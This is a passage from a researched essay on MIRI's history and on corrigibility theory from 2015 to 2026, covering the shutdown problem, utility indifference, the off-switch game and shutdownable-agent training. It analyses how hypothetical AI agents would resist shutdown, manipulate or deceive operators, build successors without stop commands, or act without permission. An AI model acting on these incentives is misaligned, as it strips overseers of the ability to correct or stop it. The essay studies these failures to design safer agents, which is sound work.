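The *2018 Update* also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to publish them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. Soares thought that writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few readers. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages of observations that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and thought most scientists could safely wait for the equations.

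He also worried that research on safe AI could help people build more powerful AI, and gave two examples to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, guarantees that errors stay within known limits but does not speed up other calculations, so its inventor could publish it without worry. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it throughout. MIRI could not tell whether its own results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

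Researchers at the institute reported that this worry made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where nobody would share anything outside the group.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and persuade donors, and that other researchers would lose the use of its ideas. He hoped to offset the damage to recruitment but expected most of the other drawbacks to be felt in full.

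One main argument for privacy was that it saved time on exposition, which matters most if powerful AI is close. The other was that publishing could help others build it, though Soares acknowledged that this danger matters most if they have many years to develop MIRI's ideas. MIRI's staff could not agree on which case was more likely, so he chose a policy meant to be safe in both.

Abram Demski, who worked under the policy, came to think that it had slowed the research down. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he wrote that secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets, and that it had left him feeling somewhat burned out. MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if its researchers found a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what. He still thought that some research, mainly work on dangerous AI capabilities, should stay secret. His view is one researcher's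 impression, and MIRI's belief that secrecy sped up thinking was also an impression. The policy left little evidence that could settle the question.

### "Largely failed"

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private project to find new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was slow progress. He argued that the field was working to a deadline, so researchers whose work was going too slowly to meet it should switch to something with a better chance.

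Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others began new experiments. The leadership was still unconvinced by anyone else's approach and pessimistic about most alternatives in the field.

Soares's verdict covered the work that began in 2017, not agent foundations, which was still producing public results in 2020. Garrabrant had published Cartesian frames, a model of agency in which the line between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Earlier models took that line as given. MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false, as its two most interesting public results of the year.

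Outsiders cannot check whether the 2017 project was a dead end, because MIRI published neither the results nor an explanation of what went wrong. Soares thought the theory might still be sound.

### Policy first

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while supporting agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 projects on a smaller scale. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better.

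MIRI made the decision because of two changes in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. Politicians and the public also took warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful about a technical solution arriving in time and more hopeful, from a very low starting point, about persuading governments.

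In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years. Nine years is not much shorter than the time agent foundations research had already been going. A researcher who expected the next decade to go as well as the last might still have thought the work worth doing, so MIRI's pessimism must have come from its view of the pace of research as well as from how soon it expected AGI. Soares and Yudkowsky were also pessimistic because they believed that people should not try to align AGI at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter.

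One person at MIRI added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength over the medium and long term. They argued that MIRI's experience in agent foundations could produce theoretical frameworks to support safety standards, and that regulators and company decision-makers would listen to strong technical arguments.

### The closing of the team

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it run as an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's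 legal umbrella, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team's work.

Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision, and then on applying for grants and looking for a job. About five weeks after leaving, he had no funding.

Several observers asked why MIRI would close the programme when its new strategy was to seek a government halt to AI development, which would give theorists the extra years they needed. A member of MIRI's staff answered that the leadership thought agent foundations did more good than harm, but did not have enough hope in it in particular to keep supporting it. MIRI continued to fund a little other alignment research, so its decision was based partly on doubts about the programme itself and not only on lack of time.

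The theorists lost their jobs because MIRI changed its mind, and those whose later work is public mostly kept to the same questions. MIRI never cited a theorem or a counterexample that had defeated agent foundations, and it did not move its money into experiments on language models.

### Whether the money ran out

A lack of money does not explain the closing. MIRI's spending roughly tripled between 2017 and 2019. It had projected a 2019 budget of $3.5 million, but MIRI (2024) puts its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 at $5.4 million to $7.7 million. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from others. It spent more than that in 2020, partly on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Even so, MIRI (2020) called its funding situation good, and the institute held no fundraiser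 that winter.

MIRI's revenue seems to have been exceptionally high in 2021. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that cites ProPublica's database of charity tax filings, reports $25.6 million, partly from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. If that is right, MIRI's revenue exceeded its spending by at least $17.9 million in the year after it declared its main project a failure.

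| Year | Spending | Income and reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $1.9 million | about $3.16 million raised by 1 December |
| 2018 | $2.8 million planned | $1.25 million due from Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | at least $5.4 million | last formal fundraiser until 2025 |
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the peak | about $6.4 million received by December |
| 2021 | between $5.4 and $7.7 million | $25.6 million revenue (Longterm Wiki) |
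| 2022 | $5.4 million, the low | no fundraiser |
| 2023 | between $5.4 and $7.7 million | no fundraiser |
| 2024 | $5.6 million projected | $16 million reserves projected for year end |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million | $10 million reserves before a year-end fundraiser |

MIRI expected to end the year in which it dropped the theorists with enough money for just over two more years. In December 2024 it told supporters that it did not know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for policy work under its new strategy, though it thought the new message might be easier to sell. By the end of 2025 it needed $6 million to restore its usual two-year reserve, and it launched its first fundraiser in six years.

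### The researchers after MIRI

Demski continued working on agent foundations as an independent researcher, after colleagues inside and outside MIRI advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. His main project was still the tiling problem, which he now extended to people who must decide whether to trust an AI. An agent's successor could change almost everything about itself as long as it kept the properties that matter for safety.

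He opened a Patreon account to raise monthly donations, hoping to spend less time defending his work in grant applications. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters paying the highest rate to make up an annual salary. He also wanted to do some work on using modern AI to speed up safety research, and planned to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public.

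Supporters tried to give the theorists a new institutional home by setting up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little, and the researchers mostly went back to applying for money individually. Some organisers thought a looser arrangement would suit the work better anyway, since the team had no common leader or agenda and members could follow their own ideas.

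The ILIAD conferences, which began in Berkeley in 2024, brought agent foundations theorists together with people who apply mathematics to neural networks. Alex Altair runs Dovetail, a small research group that has also held a fellowship for newcomers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names Demski, Altair, Sam Eisenstat and five others as working on agent foundations. It treats tiling agents as a separate line of work and names only Demski there.

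Some research on agent foundations continued in 2025. Garrabrant and colleagues published work on factored space models, which concern causes at different levels of abstraction. Marcus Hutter and Cole Wyeth formally analysed how Hutter's AIXI fails when the agent is part of its own world.

According to Arb Research, two British public bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the AI Security Institute, help fund Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a related programme that includes infra-Bayesianism. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also support it. Theorists can therefore find funding outside MIRI, but Demski's and AFFINE's difficulties suggest that few funders support such work.

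### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had not been on MIRI's team, published one of the clearest recent results in *Natural Latents* (2025). They studied whether two minds that describe the same world in different terms must share any concepts. This matters for safety because people might want to find their own concepts, such as "human" or "harm", inside an AI's model of the world. They could then check what the AI is aiming at, or replace its goal with one that refers to what its users value.

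A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity in a model that helps explain the observations. Suppose a workshop makes two kinds of biased coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. You pick a coin without knowing its kind and flip it 100 times. The first 50 results are $X_1$ and the last 50 are $X_2$. The kind of coin is a latent, written $\Lambda$.

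A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once you know the latent, learning one set of observations gives you no further information about the other.

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

If you don't know the kind of coin, 45 heads in the first half of the flips lead you to expect about 45 in the second. Once you know the kind, the first half no longer affects your forecast.

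The second condition is redundancy: you can work out the latent from either set of observations alone. In the exact case there are two functions such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

In the coin example, you can look at either half of the flips and see whether there are more heads or tails. A tails-biased coin has about a one in a trillion chance of giving 25 or more heads in 50 flips, so redundancy holds almost exactly.

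Other candidates fail one of the two conditions. The number of heads in the first half passes mediation because it contains all the information the first half gives about the second, but it fails redundancy because you can't determine it from the second half. A constant passes redundancy trivially but fails mediation because it carries no information about either half.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every sequence of flips but explain them with different latents. Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ is the kind of coin. Bob has never heard of kinds. He thinks in terms of the machine that stamped the coin and the metal it used, and his latents $\Lambda_B$ account for all the dependence between the two halves. According to the theorem, Bob's latents must determine Alice's. The exact case has a short proof:

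1. Fix the values of Bob's latents. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent.
2. Alice's latent equals $f_1(X_1)$ and also equals $f_2(X_2)$. Functions of independent quantities are independent, so Alice's latent is independent of itself.
3. If it takes some value with probability $p$, independence requires $p = p \times p$, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Alice's latent therefore has a single possible value once Bob's are fixed.

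So Alice can be sure that her concept exists somewhere in Bob's model, even though she knows nothing about how he thinks. If Bob's latents are also natural, the argument works in both directions and the two descriptions differ only in their labels. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds when there are small errors in the conditions, which is necessary in the coin example because of that one chance in a trillion. They also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation.

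The theorem does not guarantee that natural latents exist. For example, two witnesses might each report whether a car ran a red light and agree 75% of the time, with every combination of answers possible. Any quantity that could always be determined from either report alone would have to be constant, because each answer from one witness sometimes occurs with each answer from the other. A constant cannot explain why the witnesses tend to agree, so there is no exact natural latent here. If two groups of 50 independent witnesses replace them, each group's majority is almost certain to be right, and whether the car ran the light becomes a natural latent. The theory therefore suits facts that leave plenty of evidence in many places.

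Its other assumption, that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions, is harder to meet in the cases that matter for safety, because a powerful AI may predict much better than the people who want to understand it. Arb Research lists four critiques of this line of work, including one by Soares.

### Condensation

Eisenstat, who had also worked on agent foundations at MIRI, approached the same problem in *Condensation*, a 2025 theory of concepts based on how information is stored. Ordinary compression is meant to give the shortest description of all the data together, but a reader who wants one item may have to unpack everything. Condensation also measures how much stored information must be read to answer narrower questions. It divides the information into pieces and labels each piece with the observations it helps to reconstruct.

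Suppose two reports contain 10 bits of information each and share 4 of them, so the pair contains 16 bits. Storing each report whole makes both easy to read but takes 20 bits. Putting everything in a single file takes only 16 bits, but anyone who wants the first report must read all of them. The best arrangement is a shared piece of 4 bits and two private pieces of 6, which takes 16 bits in total and requires reading only 10 for either report.

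In an ideal arrangement for two observations, the shared piece meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. One can recover it from either observation, and once it is known, the observations have nothing else in common. Two people who each find an ideal arrangement must therefore agree on the shared piece, whatever they call it. Eisenstat's theory covers many observations, with a possible piece for every group of them. A concept such as "dog" would be a piece of information that helps to reconstruct many observations and that a mind stores once because storing it repeatedly would be wasteful.

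Both theories return to the problem that MIRI's researchers called embedded world-models and make it more specific by asking when two models of the world must have parts in common. Some results are building on each other, as they would in a slow-moving field, but neither theory uses logical induction, the strongest result of the MIRI years.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair titled his 2025 essay on the field *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, and the work on natural latents fits that description. Mathematicians usually judge a theorem by its depth or by what it helps to prove, and the exact version of the natural latents theorem can be proved in three lines. Its value depends on whether its two conditions capture what a concept is, which no proof can establish. Scientists would test whether they do by experiment, but the theory is meant for minds more capable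 than any that existed when the programme began, so an experiment on present systems would answer only part of the question.

This makes the work hard to judge. Soares complained in 2018 that no AI outlet would publish a paper whose main claim was that its writers had become less confused about something. He added that the right idea tends to sound obvious once somebody has stated it clearly, and apologised that his own academic papers had not explained well what he had been confused about before. The computer scientists who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016 faced the same difficulty, as does any grant-maker considering an application from a former team member.

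## Corrigibility theory, 2015 to 2026

Corrigibility theory came out of the same MIRI agenda as logical induction, but outsiders can judge its progress more easily. Its founding paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), listed what a solution would have to achieve, and later researchers have often measured their proposals against that list. The paper began by explaining why a rational agent has reason to resist correction by default.

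An agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U will usually score higher on U if it keeps running and keeps U as its goal. If its programmers gave it U by mistake, the agent gains nothing, by the standard of U, from letting them fix the error. It may score higher by deceiving them, even if it understands what goal they meant to give it.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues reduced the question to an agent with a shutdown button. They had no plan to fit buttons to real machines but wanted a case small enough for proofs. They assumed that the programmers had already written two utility functions: $U_N$, a flawed first attempt at their real goals, and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down safely. The task was to combine them into one function for an agent that meets five requirements:

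1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make somebody else press it.
4. It builds new agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues $U_N$.

The obvious combination uses $U_N$ until somebody presses the button and $U_S$ afterwards. Suppose the agent's normal task is worth 10, shutting down is worth nothing, and there is an even chance that the operators will press the button. The agent can talk them out of it, which cuts the chance to 10% but lowers the value of the task to 9. Leaving the operators alone yields 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, and manipulating them yields 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent therefore manipulates them, which breaks the second requirement.

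Raising the value of shutdown to 20 instead gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down. It gets 15 on average if it leaves the operators alone and 18.9 if it spends 1 to raise the chance that they press the shutdown button to 90%. Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that its operators would switch it off.

If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the agent gains nothing from either kind of manipulation. But the right value changes as the agent works, because winning a lottery gives it more to lose from shutdown and a setback gives it more to gain.

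Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button. They rejected the idea because the agent would still have a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil.

### Utility indifference

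The most promising repair came from Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, who had proposed it in 2010. *Utility indifference* adjusts the value of shutdown automatically, so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. Let *a* be the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. The combined function is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

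with the correction term

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

The first part of the correction pays the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part cancels whatever it expects from shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a] + f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a],$$

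which is also what it expects if nobody does. The probability of a press drops out, and the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button.

This design meets the first requirement. Once somebody presses the button, the correction is a fixed amount that no later action can change, so the agent maximises $U_S$. The design also meets the fifth, since the agent behaves like a normal $U_N$ maximiser until the button is pressed. It will not give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely, so it avoids the simple manipulation in the example above.

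The fourth requirement fails completely. Suppose the agent is writing control software for a fleet of building machines. Software with a stop command is worth 100 in normal operation, and software without one is worth 101 because it takes less time to write. If somebody presses the button, $U_S$ gives 0 for machines that stop and −1,000,000 for machines that carry on. The correction for the software without a stop command is 101 + 1,000,000, which exactly cancels the penalty. The agent therefore values that software at 101 and the safe version at 100, so it leaves out the stop command.

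The second and third requirements fail in a stranger way. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given "no press" rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent unable to reach its own button could commit itself to destructive acts after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

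They thought better reasoning about hypothetical choices might cure this second fault, but that would have required a theory of counterfactuals, which functional decision theory also lacked. The failure over successors looked harder to fix because it comes from the same compensation that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoided this failure but made the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

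Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of the two functions would work and wondered whether a solution would have to abandon utility maximisation, but they proved neither point. When MIRI announced the paper in October 2014, it described even this simple problem as "wide-open".

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley's new Center for Human-Compatible AI instead made the robot uncertain about its goal. The robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that is, and treats a press of the off switch as evidence of what the person wants. The paper was an early use of assistance games, models in which a machine and a person share a goal that only the person knows.

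The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, which gives *U*, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The human knows *U*, approves if it is at least zero and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting therefore gives the larger of *U* and 0 in every case:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Asking is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

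Suppose a robot can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. If the robot instead defers to a perfect judge, who approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 2 is the expected loss that the judge prevents.

The result depends on what the human knows about the action. If the switch were triggered at random, or the human pressed it without regard to the action's merits, waiting would yield a weighted average of *U* and 0, which is never higher than the larger of the two.

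Now suppose the judge errs a fifth of the time. She approves the good action with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 \;-\; 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 7.2 - 0.4 = 6.8$$

This is less than 7, so the robot stops deferring. With an error rate of ε, deferring is worth 9 − 11ε, which falls below 7 once ε exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. More generally, if *G* is the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good, *B* is the expected loss from the others, and acting beats doing nothing, the robot defers only while the error rate is below *B*/(*G* + *B*). The more confident the robot is, the smaller *B* becomes and the lower this threshold falls.

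Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a milder kind of error, in which people seldom get important choices wrong. The human approves an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a higher β means she is more erratic. At β = 5, she approves the good action in the example 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time, so deferring is worth about 7.9 and the robot still defers. At β = 10, the rates are 73% and 12%, and deferring is worth only 6.3.

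*The Off-Switch Game* argues that robots should sometimes refuse to defer to humans. For example, it says a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. It also shows that a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, then solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

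Before the Berkeley paper appeared, Soares and colleagues had doubted that uncertainty about goals would make an AI accept being switched off. In their example, an AI has the goal of maximising people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself. The off-switch theorem avoids this case by assuming that the robot is uncertain about what the human values.

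### Faulty beliefs, false signals and private information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with support from MIRI, turned this worry into worked examples. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the rest, and only she knows which case applies. A safe action is always worth 1. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the robot assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54.

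The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because that action beats 1 in both cases. She loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and can never gain more than 2, so her expected result is negative whatever she does. An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because nothing she tells the faulty robot would make shutting down look worthwhile to it.

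Hard-wired shutdown helps because the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that heads for the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference. It worked if the robot lost something by avoiding the switch, but failed if the robot could gain even a trivial amount, for example by reusing the switch's parts.

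Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. The off-switch theorem requires every relevant part of the robot's beliefs and reward function to be free of serious errors. People need an off switch most when the programmers have made mistakes, which is when the theorem may not apply.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming any bug. In his example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Alice would like the hotel in nine cases out of ten, with an average value of 45, and dislike it in the tenth, with an average of −5. So *G* is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and *B* is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and Rob stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer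 exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. People mishear each other, lie and deceive themselves about what they want, so an error rate of 1.2% is easy to imagine. Neth added that making Rob more confident can produce a similar case for any error rate above zero.

An agent that values learning about people's wishes may still overrule them. At an error rate of 2%, for example, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice's answer if it could then do as it liked, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

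Neth also doubted that advanced AI would always value learning. The theorem behind that idea assumes an agent that is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general. An agent that thinks it might update wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information. This creates a dilemma for anyone trying to prove an AI safe, because the strong assumptions that give strong guarantees may not describe any real machine, and weaker ones that describe many machines prove little.

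Another assumption of the original game was that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the old type or the new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

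| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2. This plan's overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best plan therefore includes acting without permission, even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

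Garber and colleagues proved that telling the human more or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often, rather than more. Allowing limited communication between the two can have the same effect.

The off-switch theorem remains true under its assumptions, but these papers showed how much it depends on them. The approach has failed to guarantee that an AI will always let people switch it off, though it still gives a useful reason why a machine should often ask people before acting.

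### The quiet years

The first burst of work ran from 2015 to 2018, when Carey's paper was formally published. Garber and colleagues, who reviewed attempts to relax the game's assumptions, cite two papers from 2017 and 2018, then none until 2022, when Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave studied repeated interactions and costly human feedback. Meanwhile, a few researchers refined indifference methods until 2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of possible research directions, gave corrigibility its own heading but relied on the 2015 definition and Carey's 2017 paper.

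The quiet period therefore seems to have lasted from about 2018 to 2022, though these dates rest on one paper's list of earlier work, which may be incomplete. Related mathematical work on whether most goals favour gaining power appeared in those years, mainly from people who worked on impact measures.

Corrigibility theory stalled in this period, though nobody proved that its aim was unachievable. It looks more like a slow field than an abandoned one, because some of the same researchers took part in its revival. Russell co-wrote both the off-switch paper of 2016 and the partially observable version of 2024, which generalises the earlier theorem. Carey returned to the subject in 2023 with Tom Everitt, and they added requirements to the original five, such as keeping people well enough informed to know when to ask for a shutdown.

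### Agents that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley brought the shutdown problem back to decision theory. His 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can make a press of its shutdown button more or less likely. The theorem has six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it has no objection to tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out and criticises the theorem.

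Thornley's solution is an agent that has no preference between stopping now and running on. This lack of preference cannot be indifference, because any improvement in what an indifferent agent expects from running on would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent finds stopping now with 2 coins exactly as good as running on and collecting 5. It prefers 6 coins to 5, so by transitivity it must prefer running on and collecting 6 to stopping with 2.

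People often have no preference between two options, even after one is slightly improved. Someone torn between becoming a teacher or a nurse usually remains torn if the school offers another $100. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run to its end. Such an agent prefers 6 coins to 5 if both runs last equally long, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever happens in either.

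An agent that compares only runs of equal length would refuse to pay one coin to raise its chance of a long run from 50% to 90%. Whether the run turned out short or long, the agent would end with one coin fewer than in a run of the same length without the payment.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. In one kind of grid, stepping on a button makes the run last longer. Training reduces an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. Within each length, it still gets more reward for collecting more coins.

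The researchers scored the agents on two measures. The first, Neutrality, shows how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

With two possible run lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses the longer one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always makes the same choice. The second measure, Usefulness, divides the coins an agent collects in a run by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, then averages over the lengths it chooses.

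The first agents learned to do well on both measures, and the paper appeared in a machine-learning journal in December 2025. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and new grids. On grids outside the training set, the trained agents scored higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents, by 11% with the standard learning algorithm PPO and by 18% with another, A2C. Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reported maximum Usefulness and nearly maximum Neutrality for a fine-tuned language model. In tests on unfamiliar problems, the trained agents were significantly less likely than others to give something up to influence when they would shut down.

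Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step run, or press the button to get a five-step run and collect two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets two coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 1.5 on average. Both score the maximum on Usefulness, because each collects all the coins available in the time it has. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. The gains of 11% and 18% are therefore no evidence that neutral agents get more done overall.

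Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be either in jail or free, and that in both cases he would rather have kept his money. The tax-dodger ignores the effect of paying on his chance of jail, just as a neutral agent ignores its own influence on how long it runs. But Thornley's method depends on the agent ignoring this influence, since an agent that took it into account would have a reason to protect itself. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often a useful machine needs to extend its own running time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that Usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They plan to give agents clear ways to affect their running time during training, such as asking for more time, and they hope that in ordinary use the agents will work well but will not sacrifice anything to delay shutdown.

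Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows shutdown to be hard in the cases that matter. A dog prefers eating something foul to leaving it alone, but drops it when its owner says so. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running but stop when people ask, because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong or cares about respecting their wishes. The first reason is the argument of the off-switch game, which Carey and Neth had already shown to depend on the AI's beliefs. The second assumes that training has gone at least partly right. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects an AI to ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe needs an argument beyond the theorem.

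Thornley's version of the problem also omits the requirement that any successors an agent builds can be shut down, which is the requirement utility indifference most clearly failed to meet. An agent could meet his conditions by shutting down when its own button is pressed, even if it builds machines that do not.

### One goal, or several in order

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. This drops the fifth requirement, that the agent should otherwise pursue a normal task. The agent's sole aim would be to help its operators, including helping them correct it. It would do useful work only as part of that aim, and no other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. Harms later published his own account of the proposal's flaws.

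Any plan of this kind needs a precise definition of correction, and Soares and colleagues had found even "shut down" hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machines at once, but if it had to dismantle everything first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed another single-goal design, in which an AI's only final goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such agents would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson argued that their design can overcome this problem.

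In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi took the opposite approach and divided the goal into parts. The paper begins with the nearest thing the programme has to a dead-end result, a proof that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every world of a certain kind. In these worlds, the agent can observe only part of its surroundings and maximises a single stream of rewards. Besides its ordinary actions, it can switch itself off, after which it earns nothing, or tamper with its own reward, after which every reward is more than twice the largest it could earn by honest work.

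The theorem confirms part of what Soares and colleagues suspected ten years earlier, but it rules out only agents that add up a single stream of rewards, in environments that offer a strong incentive to cheat. Nayebi's proposal therefore uses five separate measures, including deference to people, keeping the off switch available and performance on the task. He ranks them so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference.

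*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a procedure that can turn any goal into a corrigible version of itself. The procedure meets the first three requirements and the fifth, and an extension deals with successors. On paper, it matches the original list best of these proposals, but the work includes little on how reliably a trained system would adopt the new goal.

All these designs start from the problem that Soares and colleagues posed, and several directly address one of its known failures. Ten years of work has produced partial solutions and a clearer view of which requirements conflict. No design is generally accepted, and only Thornley's has a record of experiments on trained agents comparable to the one described above.

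### Corrigibility after language models

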